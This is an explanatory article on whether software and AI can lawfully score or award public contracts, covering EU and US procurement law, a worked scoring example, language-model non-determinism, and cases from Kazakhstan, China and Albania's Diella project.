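# Automated decisions in public procurement: can AI lawfully and safely score or award public contracts?

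## How is a public contract awarded, and where can software take part?

Public procurement is how public bodies buy goods, services and building works, from school meals to motorways. It accounts for about 13% of GDP in the mostly wealthy member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to the OECD's *AI in public procurement*. In the European Union, it amounts to around €2.6 trillion a year, or 15% of GDP, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*.

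Because the money is public, the law generally does not let officials simply pick a supplier they like. For all but small contracts, the public buyer (the contracting authority) normally has to run a competition, or tender. Companies submit bids, the authority compares them using criteria it has already published, and losing bidders can challenge the result before a review body or a court. Authorities have long used software to exchange documents with bidders. Software that evaluates the bids is newer, and it raises the question of whether a machine's score or choice can be lawful, accurate enough, and able to withstand a losing bidder's challenge.

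"Automation" can mean three arrangements, which differ greatly in risk. In rule-based evaluation, software applies a fixed, published formula to numbers in the bids, and anyone with the same numbers gets the same result. In AI-assisted evaluation, a model summarises, checks or scores the bids, and a human takes the formal decision. In an automated award, a system names the winner and no human decides on the individual case. Whether an award is automated therefore depends on whether a human takes the decision, not on how capable the software is. Where price is the only criterion, a short script that sorts the bids and sends out the letters could make the award without any AI. If an official takes the decision, the award is not automated, even when a very capable model scores every bid.

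George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection*, an article on United States federal purchasing, sorts software tools by technology. Simple checkers follow predefined rules, machine-learning classifiers group text by patterns in their training data, and generative systems draft evaluations or recommend strengths and weaknesses. The article argues, rightly, it seems, that tools need more explanation and oversight as their work moves from procedure towards subjective analysis.

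### From the notice to the eligible bids

A city that wants a company to run its IT help desk publishes a notice and tender documents. These describe the service and set out the award criteria, the standards by which the city will compare bids, with their weights. The European Union's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014), the main European law on public contracts, requires the city to publish the weight of each criterion unless price alone decides. If weighting is impossible for objective reasons, the city must list the criteria in order of importance. The criteria must relate to the subject of the contract, must not give the city an "unrestricted freedom of choice", and must come with specifications that let it verify what bidders tell it. If the city later uses a model that gives higher marks to fluent prose, and fluency is not among the criteria, the city has in effect applied a criterion that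 it never published.

Much of the existing software works at this early stage, or before it. A 2023 survey of procurement platforms, cited by the OECD, found that 54% of AI-based tools supported planning and pre-tender work, 31% the tender itself and 4% the supply phase, while the rest covered the whole cycle. In Ukraine, the ProZorro purchasing system uses machine learning to predict the right classification code for a product, which helps suppliers find the notice. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026) describes South Korean authorities using AI to predict demand and recommend tenders to suppliers, and tools in the United States and Paraguay that match small firms with contracts they might win. None of these tools compares bids. Their mistakes can still do some damage, for example when a wrong code hides a notice from the companies it is meant for, but a human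 can correct them before anyone has lost a contract.

Companies then submit their bids by a deadline, and the authority must not open them early. With paper bids, sealed envelopes prevented this. UNCITRAL (2026), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, is discussing a possible update to its procurement law that would clarify how a "sealed envelope" works on a digital platform. Software can lock the files until the deadline, record when they arrive, count pages and check for missing attachments. These tasks all follow fixed rules and are easy to explain to a bidder who complains.

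Next the city checks who may compete. European Union law requires it to exclude certain companies, such as those with a final conviction for corruption or fraud, and the city may also set minimum requirements for finances and experience. In some procedures it may examine the bids before running these checks, provided the checks remain impartial and transparent. Software is well suited to looking up a conviction or a tax debt in a register. According to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*, the European Commission proposed on 9 September 2026 to replace the three main procurement directives with a single regulation. Under that proposal, a Europe-wide digital marketplace would let buyers run automated eligibility checks.

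Other checks require judgment. Some grounds for exclusion are discretionary, and a company with a bad record may argue that it has reformed enough to compete. When a document is missing, the authority can often ask the bidder to supply it. A program that rejects every incomplete file removes that option and may reject the best bid.

### How one point decides a contract

An evaluation panel of officials or experts scores the eligible bids. Suppose price counts for 40 points and quality for 60. A common formula gives each bid 40 × (lowest price ÷ its own price) points, so the cheapest bid gets all 40 and the others get proportionally fewer. The panel awards the quality points after reading how each of the two remaining companies would staff and run the help desk.

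| Bid | Price (euros) | Price points | Quality points | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 1,000,000 | 40.00 | 52 | 92.00 |
| B | 1,100,000 | 36.36 | 55 | 91.36 |

A wins by 0.64 points. If the panel had given B 56 for quality instead of 55, B would have won with 92.36. B would have had to cut its bid by about 29,000 euros to gain that point through price, but the panel can give or withhold it based on how it reads a single paragraph.

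Rule-based evaluation suits the price column. Software does the division without slips, and both bidders can repeat the calculation. But a correct formula can still produce a wrong award from a wrong input. Suppose a third company, C, bids 800,000 euros and has a poor quality score of 30. C now sets the lowest price, so A drops to 32 price points and 84 in total, while B drops to 29.09 and 84.09. B has overtaken A, although neither changed its bid, and C finishes last with 70. With these quality scores, any valid third bid below 825,000 euros puts B ahead of A. If C passed the eligibility check by mistake, the contract therefore goes to B when it should have gone to A.

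AI can help evaluate the quality of bids. George Mason University lists tools that can sort a bid's text by criterion, compare it with the requirements, flag contradictions and condense long passages for the panel. Some also propose strengths, weaknesses or scores. Even tools that don't can affect the result. In the article's hypothetical example, an agency receives twenty technical proposals (the American word for bids) of several hundred pages each and uses software to summarise them. The evaluators still read the proposals and set the ratings themselves, but a losing bidder complains that the summary left out an advantage described deep in its proposal. In the A-and-B tender, an omission worth one point would be enough to give the contract to the wrong company.

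The share of points that requires this kind of reading may well grow. Under the European Commission's proposal, quality would generally carry at least 30% of the weight, and at least 50% in labour-intensive contracts. Authorities could still award contracts on price alone where the specifications themselves ensure quality.

### Why a language model may not give the same score twice

The tools that read bids in this way mostly rely on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It generates a bid's score and the written reasons for it in the same way as any other text.

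*The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how a model picks each token as a weighted random choice, controlled by a setting called temperature. Above zero, the model sometimes picks a less likely token, so two runs on the same bid can give different results. At zero, it should always pick the most likely token and produce the same output, but in practice the output often varies. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) sets out an explanation from researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a very slightly different sum. This usually has no effect on the output, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes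 afterwards builds on that token. A bid's score could therefore depend, in a small way, on other users' requests at the same moment.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems with specially written low-level code that return identical output on every run. The paper also notes that a cloud provider may replace the model behind an unchanged name without telling anyone, which such code does not prevent. An authority that has to reproduce a score before a judge months later would need to have fixed the exact model version as well as the settings, and even a reproducible score can be wrong.

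A cheaper remedy is to score each bid several times and take the average. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) draws on earlier findings that this improves results on academic documents, as does slightly varying the wording of the instructions each time. Suppose the correct quality scores in the A-and-B tender are 52 and 55, and an evaluator, human or machine, misses each by a random error with an assumed standard deviation of one point. (Measured errors vary with the model and the task.) If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. B wrongly wins if the gap moves by more than 0.64 points in its favour, which happens about one time in three. With the average of nine independent scorings per bid, it happens about one time in eleven. Averaging does not remove a bias that all nine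 runs share, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Award, standstill and challenge

Officials choose the winner of a points-based tender mostly by adding up scores, so the real decision is made earlier, when quality is scored. An official who adopts a model's scores unread therefore decides very little, which makes AI-assisted evaluation closer to automated award than the definitions suggest. In many United States purchases, the last step requires more judgment, because officials weigh a better proposal against a cheaper one without a formula to decide between them. Experts whom UNCITRAL consulted urged caution about AI both in evaluation and in "automated decision making in lieu of discretion", partly because there is so little experience with it. They suggested guidance on disclosure, record-keeping and audits for bias.

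The city now writes to the bidders. The European Union's *Council Directive of 21 December 1989* (1989), which lawyers call the Remedies Directive, requires the letter to summarize the relevant reasons and state the exact length of the standstill, the period during which the city may not sign the contract. The standstill lasts at least 10 calendar days if the city sends its decision electronically, and generally 15 if it sends it by post. Software can draft these letters in minutes, but whether they give the real reasons depends on the evaluation record, the documents that show how the panel or the model reached each score.

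During the standstill, B can challenge the award. European review bodies must have the power to suspend the procedure, set aside an unlawful decision and award damages. When an independent body hears the case at first instance, the city cannot sign the contract until that body has ruled, at least on interim measures. If the city signs too early, the contract may become ineffective. The comparable route in the United States is the bid protest. The Congressional Research Service's *GAO Bid Protests* explains that a protest to the Government Accountability Office, an independent federal watchdog, may trigger an automatic stay of the award or of work under the contract, which the agency can override on urgent grounds. The office must decide the protest within 65 to 100 days.

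It makes sense to give losing bidders this power, despite their obvious grudge, because officials spend other people's money, whereas a private firm that chooses a poor supplier loses its own. Bidders who have paid to prepare an offer under published rules also have a claim to equal treatment under them. And losers are unusually good at finding mistakes because they know their own bids in detail. If the letter faults B for offering no weekend cover when page 40 of its bid offers it, B will notice, but an auditor with hundreds of files probably would not.

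American courts accepted this reasoning in *Scanwell Laboratories v. Shaffer* (1970). The court treated a disappointed bidder as a kind of "private attorney general" who enforces the law on the public's behalf, according to *Rethinking Discretionary Bid Protests* (2021), by the procurement scholar Christopher Yukins in The Regulatory Review. UNCITRAL likewise writes in the guide to its model procurement law that challenges make the system to an important degree "self-policing", and that the prospect of a challenge deters officials from knowingly breaking the rules.

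Bidders rarely protest, however. Yukins cites a 2018 study of Defense Department purchasing by the research organisation RAND, in which bidders protested only 0.3% of contracts. The UNCITRAL guide gives several reasons. Small firms cannot afford the case, large ones may not bother over a small contract, and all of them may fear harming their relations with a future customer. They also hesitate to challenge discretionary decisions, because such challenges fail more often. This last reason is directly relevant to machine scoring, because B cannot tell from outside whether it lost a quality point to a random fluctuation in a model or to an expert's judgment, and it has little basis for a challenge unless the authority discloses how the score was produced.

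The OECD warns that a biased system can spread errors faster than a human because it can process many bids in the time a human needs for one. Challenges correct these errors one contract at a time. The UNCITRAL guide leaves systemic faults to audits and other forms of oversight.

If nobody challenges the award, or the challenge fails, the city signs with A. After that, national law may limit a wronged bidder to damages, so B has only the standstill period to find the missing point and still win the contract.

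## Where have machines already scored bids or picked winners?

In Kazakhstan, a government website picks the winners of some construction tenders without an evaluation panel. It applies a formula to figures from official registers and does not read what bidders write. Several Chinese cities and provinces use AI to read bids, but experts usually confirm the result. In none of the cases below did a system clearly both judge the quality of written bids and choose the winner without a human decision, although two Chinese pilots might have done so.

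### Awards by formula

The simplest form of machine ranking is an electronic auction, in which companies undercut one another online and software re-ranks them after each new price. People still decide which offers qualify. In Kazakhstan, the Ministry of Finance's *Public Procurement Rules* (2024) require a committee of at least three people to check the companies and their products before bidding starts in an auction of goods. The software automatically rejects clear-cut cases, such as a late bid or a starting price above the budget.

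In Ukraine's ProZorro system, software ranks the bids, but an official still makes the award. Companies lower their prices over three auction rounds. The contracting authority then examines the leading bidder's documents, and it can reject that bid for failing the requirements and turn to the next one.

The Chinese city of Changzhou has a system that scores whole bids by formula. The city's housing and construction bureau (常州市住房和城乡建设局) describes it in *关于在我市房屋建筑和市政基础设施工程招标投标领域推行应用智能辅助评标的通知* (2024), a notice that has no signing date and may be a draft. The system covers building tenders decided mainly on price. Bidders enter their licences, qualifications and past work in a public database, and the software compares the entries with the tender's requirements. It then calculates price points with randomly drawn coefficients, adds points for the company's credit rating, deducts points for lopsided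 pricing and ranks the bidders.

At the end, the Changzhou panel checks the leading bidders against their actual certificates and moves down the list if one fails. It also rechecks ten valid bidders drawn at random. If it finds a mistake in that sample, its finding stands for that bidder but does not change the proposed winners. This rule seems weak, because wrongly admitting one bidder can change who wins, as in the help-desk tender.

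### Kazakhstan's rating-point tenders

In Kazakhstan's "rating-point" tenders, the national procurement portal picks the winner, and the ministry's rules provide for no tender committee. After the deadline, the portal compares the prices and other criteria by a formula, without AI, and publishes the result. The buyer and the supplier must then sign the contract under the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Public Procurement* (2024), the law behind the rules, which has applied since January 2025. The method covers fields such as construction, design and technical supervision, according to Mondaq's *Amendments in Kazakhstan's Public Procurement Legislation*, while committees still decide most other tenders.

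The formula works through notional discounts. The portal takes each company's price, subtracts a percentage for each advantage on record, and picks the company with the lowest "conditional price". Under the rules as the ministry adopted them in October 2024, a builder gets 1% for each year of experience as a general contractor, up to a cap of 5% or 10% depending on the size of the contract. It can get up to 3% for paying more tax relative to its income and, on smaller contracts, 2% for being based in the region. It loses 0.2% for each similar tender it has already won that year. Suppose two companies compete for a small building job:

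| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| Price (tenge) | 100,000,000 | 104,000,000 |
| Experience | 2% | 4% |
| Taxes paid | 0% | 1% |
| Based in the region | 0% | 2% |
| Earlier wins this year | 0% | −0.4% |
| Total discount | 2% | 6.6% |
| Conditional price (tenge) | 98,000,000 | 97,136,000 |

Y wins although it charges 4 million tenge more. If a data error removed Y's 2% regional discount, its conditional price would rise to 99,216,000 tenge and X would win.

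*Итоги госзакупок отменили из-за технической ошибки системы в Актюбинской области*, an August 2026 report in the local newspaper Ак Жайык, describes a very similar case in the Aktobe region, where one bidder lost a 2% discount because of a fault in the transfer of data from the tax authorities to the portal. The courts found that the fault had affected the outcome, annulled the result and declared the signed contract invalid, and the cassation court upheld their rulings. The report does not specify whether this was a rating-point tender or which discount was lost, though the regional discount would fit, since the portal takes a company's location from tax records. Such an error is at least easy to prove, because anyone with the inputs can redo the calculation.

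This approach is clear, but it limits the portal to information held in a register. The law bans requirements that "cannot be precisely estimated or measured using numerical or statistical methods". The portal can consider a builder's years in business, for example, but not its plan for the site. Kazakhstan relies on people to judge quality. In ordinary tenders for goods, a committee can grant a discount for better technical features, but only if an expert opinion supports it. After that, the portal still calculates the final prices and names the winner.

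Kazakhstan comes closest to automated scoring of quality in turnkey construction, where one company designs and builds. The portal compares points for non-price criteria and names the winner. For example, a company earns 0.1 points for each year that it guarantees the load-bearing structure, and one point for each step by which it raises the building's energy class. The portal does not assess whether the design can meet these promises, but the buyer has to terminate the contract if the company breaks one. The scoring also heavily favours a company that finances the project itself, which gets 50 points, and all the other criteria no longer count. According to EY's *Amendments to the Rules on Public Procurement of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2026), the customer pays such a company back later.

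It is unclear how many rating-point tenders the portal has decided. The government's own summary, gov.kz's *The results of the new law on public procurement*, gives no separate count. It reports that these tenders take five working days, and Trend's *Kazakhstan shortens timeframes for public procurement* puts the earlier figure at 29. The government also reports 25% fewer complaints across all procurement since the new law. That is poor evidence of fewer mistakes, because the same law made complaining less attractive. The body that ran the tender now reviews complaints about it, and going to court no longer pauses the purchase.

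The law removes the ordinary complaint for automated awards. Bidders can still go to court, and more are expected to do so, according to Mondaq's summary. The Aktobe ruling shows that judges will annul a result over a data fault, so the description of the portal's choice as "final" on the website of the Parliament of Kazakhstan is an overstatement. But an ordinary complaint suspends the signing of the contract. Without that pause, a bidder in an automated tender may win its case only after the other company has started work. Since December 2025, according to EY, the portal has also rejected some complaints in other tenders without an official looking at them, when they arrive late or without documents.

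In September 2026, a council of the national chamber of entrepreneurs, Atameken, asked the finance ministry for better ways to appeal the portal's automated decisions. It warned against a system that refuses companies automatically and offers no review, according to Номад's *Совет по защите прав предпринимателей и противодействию коррупции НПП Атамекен обсудил практику* (2026). The council also reported that courts heard 30% more civil cases on procurement in 2025 and found for the businesses in 22% of them. Those figures cover every kind of tender, so they don't show how often the portal's automated decisions are wrong. Even so, two ministries proposed in November 2026 to extend automation to checks on companies in energy and utility purchases, according to Forbes.kz's *В Казахстане хотят автоматизировать проверку поставщиков в госзакупках* (2026).

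### AI that reads bids

The European tools on record mostly help buyers with their own paperwork. Osborne Clarke's *AI and public procurement in Spain* (2025) reports that Asturias uses a platform called Tendios to prepare specifications and supporting documents, and that Valencia has chosen AI systems for preventing fraud. It mentions similar initiatives in Chile, Brazil and Portugal but describes none that scores bids. Latvia's Central Finance and Contracting Agency asked researchers whether AI could reduce the manual work of evaluation. That work includes checking whether the buyer's own criteria restrict competition, according to ECM Connection's *Latvian Scientists Create A Tool For More Efficient Public Procurement Evaluation* (2026). Russia's finance ministry accepted the use of AI in procurement in September 2026, on the condition that a person keeps the final decision, according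 to Москва 24's *В Минфине РФ допустили применение ИИ в сфере закупок* (2026). Albania's government, by contrast, has announced an AI that would award every tender.

China has gone furthest in practice. In February 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, and seven other agencies issued guidelines on AI in public tendering. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that the agencies want tools with "human-like" reasoning that generate recommendations and help supervise evaluation panels. Selected provinces and cities were to start using AI for evaluation and other tasks during 2026, according to Zhu's *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (2026). The nationwide target is the end of 2027, according to BABL AI's *China Issues New Guidelines to Accelerate AI Adoption in Bidding and Tendering*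 (2026).

The phrase "AI evaluation" covers local pilots that give the AI very different amounts of power. The performance figures below come from the bodies that run the systems, usually through local newspapers or state media.

In Zhejiang province, an AI system checks documents and advises experts but does not award points. The provincial water department has used it on water projects since April 2026 and plans to use it on all of them by the end of the year, according to the Zhejiang Daily report *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (吉, 2026). The system combines Alibaba's general language model, Qwen, with more than 2,000 review rules. Over 30 water specialists spent about half a year preparing the material. They worked in pairs, with a third expert to settle disagreements, and each saw only some of the scoring points.

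One river project in the city of Shaoxing drew 288 bidders. The system tested each bid against 122 compliance points and finished in 29 minutes, with a reported accuracy of 99.9%. If that rate applies to individual checks, about 35 of the roughly 35,000 checks were wrong, and one wrong check may be enough to exclude a company.

In the technical part of a Zhejiang bid, which covers matters such as the construction plan, the AI comments on the text and experts set the scores. The operators report that in one pilot the experts deviated from the AI by 5.1% on average, and that the deviation had shrunk by more than 75% since the AI began to assist. To measure this, the system must hold some figure of its own, even if that figure doesn't count towards the bidder's score. Officials review large deviations afterwards and use them in supervision and credit records. Experts who disagree with the AI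 therefore seem to run a personal risk, so the 5.1% may reflect caution as much as real agreement. This could disadvantage unusual designs. 曾甄, the chief engineer of a provincial water design institute, told the newspaper that the AI may undervalue innovative proposals because they fall outside its historical data.

Shijiazhuang, in Hebei province, uses AI more narrowly, to check 18 objective items in construction bids, such as whether a business licence is valid, and to look for defects that would invalidate a bid. Experts can click on each finding to see the page it is based on, and they can change the result. The system logs every step. In the first tender with the system, in July 2026, five experts finished the qualification part of 29 bids in under an hour and a half. The head of the city's trading centre estimates in 河北新闻网's *AI+“双盲”，企业点赞“很阳光”* (2026) that this would have taken at least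 three hours by hand. He gives no error rate for the AI's checks.

In Guangzhou, the AI scores bids on objective criteria only, and experts confirm the scores. The city's trading company has used the system in some construction tenders and reports an accuracy above 93%, according to 陈 (2026), in *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”*. It does not explain what it counted or who judged the right answer. If up to 7% of the AI's scores are wrong, the experts need to catch those errors.

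Hefei's system may have a larger role in decisions, but the evidence is vaguer. The city's trading centre and the AI company iFLYTEK developed a language model for public tenders. In a purchase of lifts, it produced a full report in 15 minutes, a task that would typically take five experts three and a half hours. The panel examined the report and unanimously approved its conclusions, according to *Across China* (2026), an article from the state news agency Xinhua. Xinhua does not say whether the report contained scores or only findings for the panel to use.

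The same article reports that experts later reviewed 657 projects that the AI had monitored and unanimously adopted its results in all but 58 of them, a rate of 91.17%. The rate is hard to interpret as a measure of how well the AI scores bids, because much of the system's work is auditing the buyers' own tender documents, about 36,000 since the start of 2025. The experts had also already seen the AI's results when they decided whether to accept them. A fairer test would have experts score the bids first and then compare their scores with the AI's.

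Two pilots come closer to an award with no human decision. In October 2026, 中国政府采购报's *海南首例政府采购全流程AI评审落地* (2026) announced that Hainan's finance department and procurement centre had used AI for the "full process" of evaluating a framework agreement for multifunction office machines. It is unclear from that phrase who made the decision or what the AI scored. Office machines are standard products, and a buyer can compare many of their features numerically.

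Shenzhen's claim is stronger. In July 2026, the city announced its first "unmanned" evaluation of a small construction tender, for neighbourhood works in Longgang district. The tender attracted 54 bidders, 4.5 times as many as similar tenders with human evaluation. The system checked the documents, scored the bids and produced the result in 32 seconds. The buyer then reviewed the output and found no errors, according to 罗 and 冯 (2026), in *全市首个小型建设工程AI评审项目落地龙岗 “无人化”工程评审仅需32秒*. The article does not list the award criteria, nor does it state who signed the evaluation or whether the buyer finished its review before the award. The signature matters because Chinese tendering law makes the evaluation committee responsible for the evaluation and treats AI as an aid, as the Zhejiang Daily report notes.

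Shenzhen's system seems to have mostly handled questions with a right answer. The city says it deliberately began with highly standardised works of low technical complexity. An accuracy of 100% is also more plausible for checking licences and arithmetic than for judging a construction plan, on which competent experts may disagree. The speed, about 0.6 seconds per bid, is consistent with this but is weak evidence, since computers can process many bids at once.

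There are therefore no confirmed cases in which a machine judged quality and made the award alone. Shenzhen could turn out to be the first. Its award criteria and signed evaluation report would show whether the machine judged quality and whether anyone could have overruled it before the contract was awarded.

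## What became of Albania's plan to let an AI award every tender?

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised that an AI called Diella would decide every public tender in the country. By early December 2026, there was no documented case of Diella awarding a contract. The government now plans to leave the decisions to officials, and in November 2026 it was still preparing to build the purchasing system in which Diella is supposed to help them.

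### The promise

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal for public services. That year, Rama also announced a system, developed with Microsoft, that would use AI for 95% of the procurement process and remove human contact from nearly every stage. Tirfax News reported that he expected it to be fully operational by the end of 2026.

On 11 September 2025, Rama presented Diella to a meeting of his Socialist Party as a member of his new cabinet. The newspaper Dawn reported that Diella would take "all decisions on public tenders" and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) describes the job as overseeing all procurement contracts, and reports Rama's argument that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. An overseer can leave the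 award to officials, and the government has never quite settled whether Diella is meant to decide tenders or oversee them. Rama also did not explain at the time how much human oversight Diella would have, or how the government would prevent manipulation of the system, according to ProPakistani's *Albania Appoints First-Ever AI “Minister” to Fight Corruption* (2025).

### A minister without legal capacity

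The appointment rests on two presidential decrees, one of 12 September 2025 naming Rama as prime minister and one of 15 September naming his cabinet. According to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*, they give Rama direct responsibility for Diella, so a human was formally accountable for it from the start. When the avatar addressed parliament on 18 September, it used Rama's speaking time. Rama explained in Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* that this was because the decree counted Diella among his responsibilities.

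The speech dismissed the constitutional objections with the line that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). The opposition's objection was broader. Thirty-nine Democratic Party deputies asked the Constitutional Court to annul the relevant parts of both decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility that neither the constitution nor any law provides for. They also argued that he had bypassed the constitutional guarantees for appointing ministers.

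The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, but it did not find that the appointment was constitutional. It found that it could not review the decrees at all. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces its statement, which goes through three kinds of case that the court can hear:

- The court can review normative acts, which lay down general rules. It found that the disputed wording affects only the prime minister and creates no new powers or structures.
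- It can settle disputes over powers between state institutions. The deputies were not a party to such a dispute, and none had directly harmed them.
- It can examine the eligibility and appointment of constitutional office-holders. Whatever the decrees called Diella, the court found no such office-holder in the case.

The decrees therefore remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes.

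The full judgment followed on 9 November. The government won largely because the majority did not regard Diella as a minister. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court considers Diella a computer program that has no legal capacity, no rights of its own and no ability to act independently, so the rules on who may become a minister do not apply to it. Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, assets or legal liability of its own. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the provisions as unconstitutional.

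The court had no award in front of it, so it did not decide whether software may choose the winner of a tender. But it held in its October statement that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for exercising them. If so, contracting authorities kept their power to award contracts when Diella was appointed, which makes the original promise hard to keep. A company that lost a tender to a decision by Diella alone could argue that nobody with the legal power to award the contract had done so. Parliament could perhaps pass a law that lets an authority adopt a program's choice automatically, but the court did not address that possibility in its statement.

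### The software and the agency behind it

Little is public about how Diella works. Shehu (2026), in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*, describes it as still a chatbot that operates within defined parameters. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert quoted in the article, sees no public evidence that it has become an autonomous decision-maker. In February 2026, Diella won an award for government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 submissions. The award is not evidence that the software could evaluate a bid.

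The avatar's history also suggests that Diella received a new title before gaining any new capability. The actor Anila Bisha, who lent Diella her face and voice, says she signed a one-year contract in December 2024 for the e-Albania assistant only. She learned about the ministerial role while watching the cabinet presentation. She has sued the government and others for €1 million and asked a court to suspend the use of her image. The government considers the claim baseless. The lawsuit concerns her personal data and has no direct bearing on procurement.

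The Constitutional Court described Diella as a tool used to process data in public procurement and tender procedures, which suggests that it was already in use. However, the court did not need to establish whether it was in order to decide the case, and Zëri's account of the judgment mentions no particular tender. Diella's documented uses since its appointment are mostly public appearances, including the speech in parliament. Even if Diella does process tender data, that is far from awarding contracts.

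The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs Diella, is itself under investigation for corruption. It also manages e-Albania, public databases, state IT systems and procurement processes. In December 2025, Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered precautionary measures, including house arrest, against senior AKSHI officials. Anti-corruption prosecutors were investigating alleged corruption and abuse of office and, according to Shehu, reportedly suspected irregularities in tenders for digital infrastructure and services. Precautionary measures restrict suspects during an investigation and do not establish guilt, and Shehu's article reports no conviction. The agency was still under investigation in September 2026, over rigged tenders and cooperation with a criminal group, according to 24 ore's *OCCRP*, an article about a story by the investigative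 journalism network Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, goes much further, calling Diella a smokescreen for a scheme to embezzle public money. The investigation, as Shehu describes it, does not establish this accusation. The suspicions there concern how the agency awarded its own contracts, which could have been rigged without a virtual minister.

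Even so, the investigation weakens the case for Diella. The people who build and run software can take bribes even if, as Rama argued, the software itself cannot. Mark Marku, a media scholar at the University of Tirana, says in Shehu's article that when a government introduces a system to remove the corrupt human from public spending, allegations against the institution that manages the system inevitably damage its credibility. The damage would occur even if every suspect turned out to be innocent.

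### The plan in late 2026

The government's timetable has slipped. In September 2026, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, a government press release. That is most of a year after Rama had expected the system to be fully operational. In an October headline, in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*, the minister promises a start "within autumn" without naming a year. This might mean 2026, but what the government presented in November makes 2027 much more likely.

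On 17 November, Rama introduced a new model of centralised purchasing. A specialised body, the Centralised Purchasing Operator, will help ministries and other institutions plan and run their tenders. UNOPS, the United Nations agency for project services and procurement, is giving it technical support for six months. Albania intends to combine this central body with European Union procurement rules and AI that analyses risks, drafts tender documents and helps carry out the procedure. Rama said the government was "ready to start work" on the new electronic system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*.

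The most concrete part of the plan is a virtual file for each company, which Diella would fill from more than 40 public registers. Companies would no longer have to collect certificates to bid. This is a sensible use of software and needs little AI, but a fault in the register data could change who wins, as it did in Kazakhstan's Aktobe region.

The plan for the bids is less clear. Rama said that technical specifications, budget ceilings and the examination and evaluation of bids would be under Diella's supervision, and that Diella was being prepared to offer "intelligent algorithms" for every step. According to the same presentation, humans would still make the decisions. "Supervision" could mean that Diella flags possible mistakes by an evaluation panel, as the system in Zhejiang does, or that it proposes the scores and an official approves them, which might leave the official little to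 decide. The government has not said which it intends, how Diella would score quality, or what happens when an official disagrees with it.

Rama has not entirely dropped the larger ambition. Six days before the presentation, he was aiming for procurement to be done wholly through AI, according to 24 ore's *Rama*. The two positions are compatible if AI prepares everything and a human only takes the last step. He also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, to handle some procurement processes.

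His most useful promise, reported in Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni*, is that the process will not be closed inside Diella's screen and that anyone with a complaint will be able to follow it manually, page by page. He hopes this will convince companies that the results were deserved. Whether it does will depend on what those pages contain. A list of the steps the software completed would not help a losing bidder much, but the scores, the reasons for them and any changes officials made could show where it lost points.

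### What the government's figures measure

Rama's case in November rested largely on Albania's existing record. He compared procurement with surgery, where one failed operation becomes a scandal while 60,000 successful ones a year are not news. He gave these figures:

| Measure | Albania | Comparison |
|---|---:|---:|
| Procedures negotiated directly, without prior notice | 2.4% last year | 31% in 2012 |
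| Contracts with only one bid, 2025 | 23% | 32.3% in the European Union |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized firms | 93% | 46% in the European Union |
| Procurement score from SIGMA, an OECD and EU programme that assesses public administration | 81 out of 100 | Highest in the region |

The fall from 31% to 2.4% is the strongest of these figures. A procedure without a notice gives most companies no chance to compete, so the fall should be a real improvement. But the figure measures the share of procedures, not the share of spending. If a country ran 976 open tenders worth €50,000 each and negotiated 24 contracts worth €2 million each without a notice, those 24 would be only 2.4% of its procedures but about half of its spending. Albania's split by value would show how much this matters.

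The single-bid comparison also favours Albania, though the Albanian and European figures may not cover contracts of the same size. More than one bid does not guarantee competition, because companies can agree in advance who will win and submit losing bids for show. The share of small firms is even weaker evidence, because it again counts contracts rather than their value, and Rama acknowledged that the European Union's economy has a different structure.

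These figures are not evidence for Diella, because they describe procurement before the government began building the new system. If anything, they show how much a country can achieve by requiring notices and competition. They also show a limit on what an AI evaluator could add, since 23% of contracts drew a single bid, and even a perfectly honest and accurate evaluator would have had no other company to choose for them.

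## Does taking discretion away from officials reduce corruption?

Taking discretion away from officials seems to help mainly in countries where the state is weak. In countries with capable administrations, stricter rules tend to go with worse purchasing. The studies concern legal rules, officials' autonomy and ordinary electronic tendering, and none tested an AI that scores bids.

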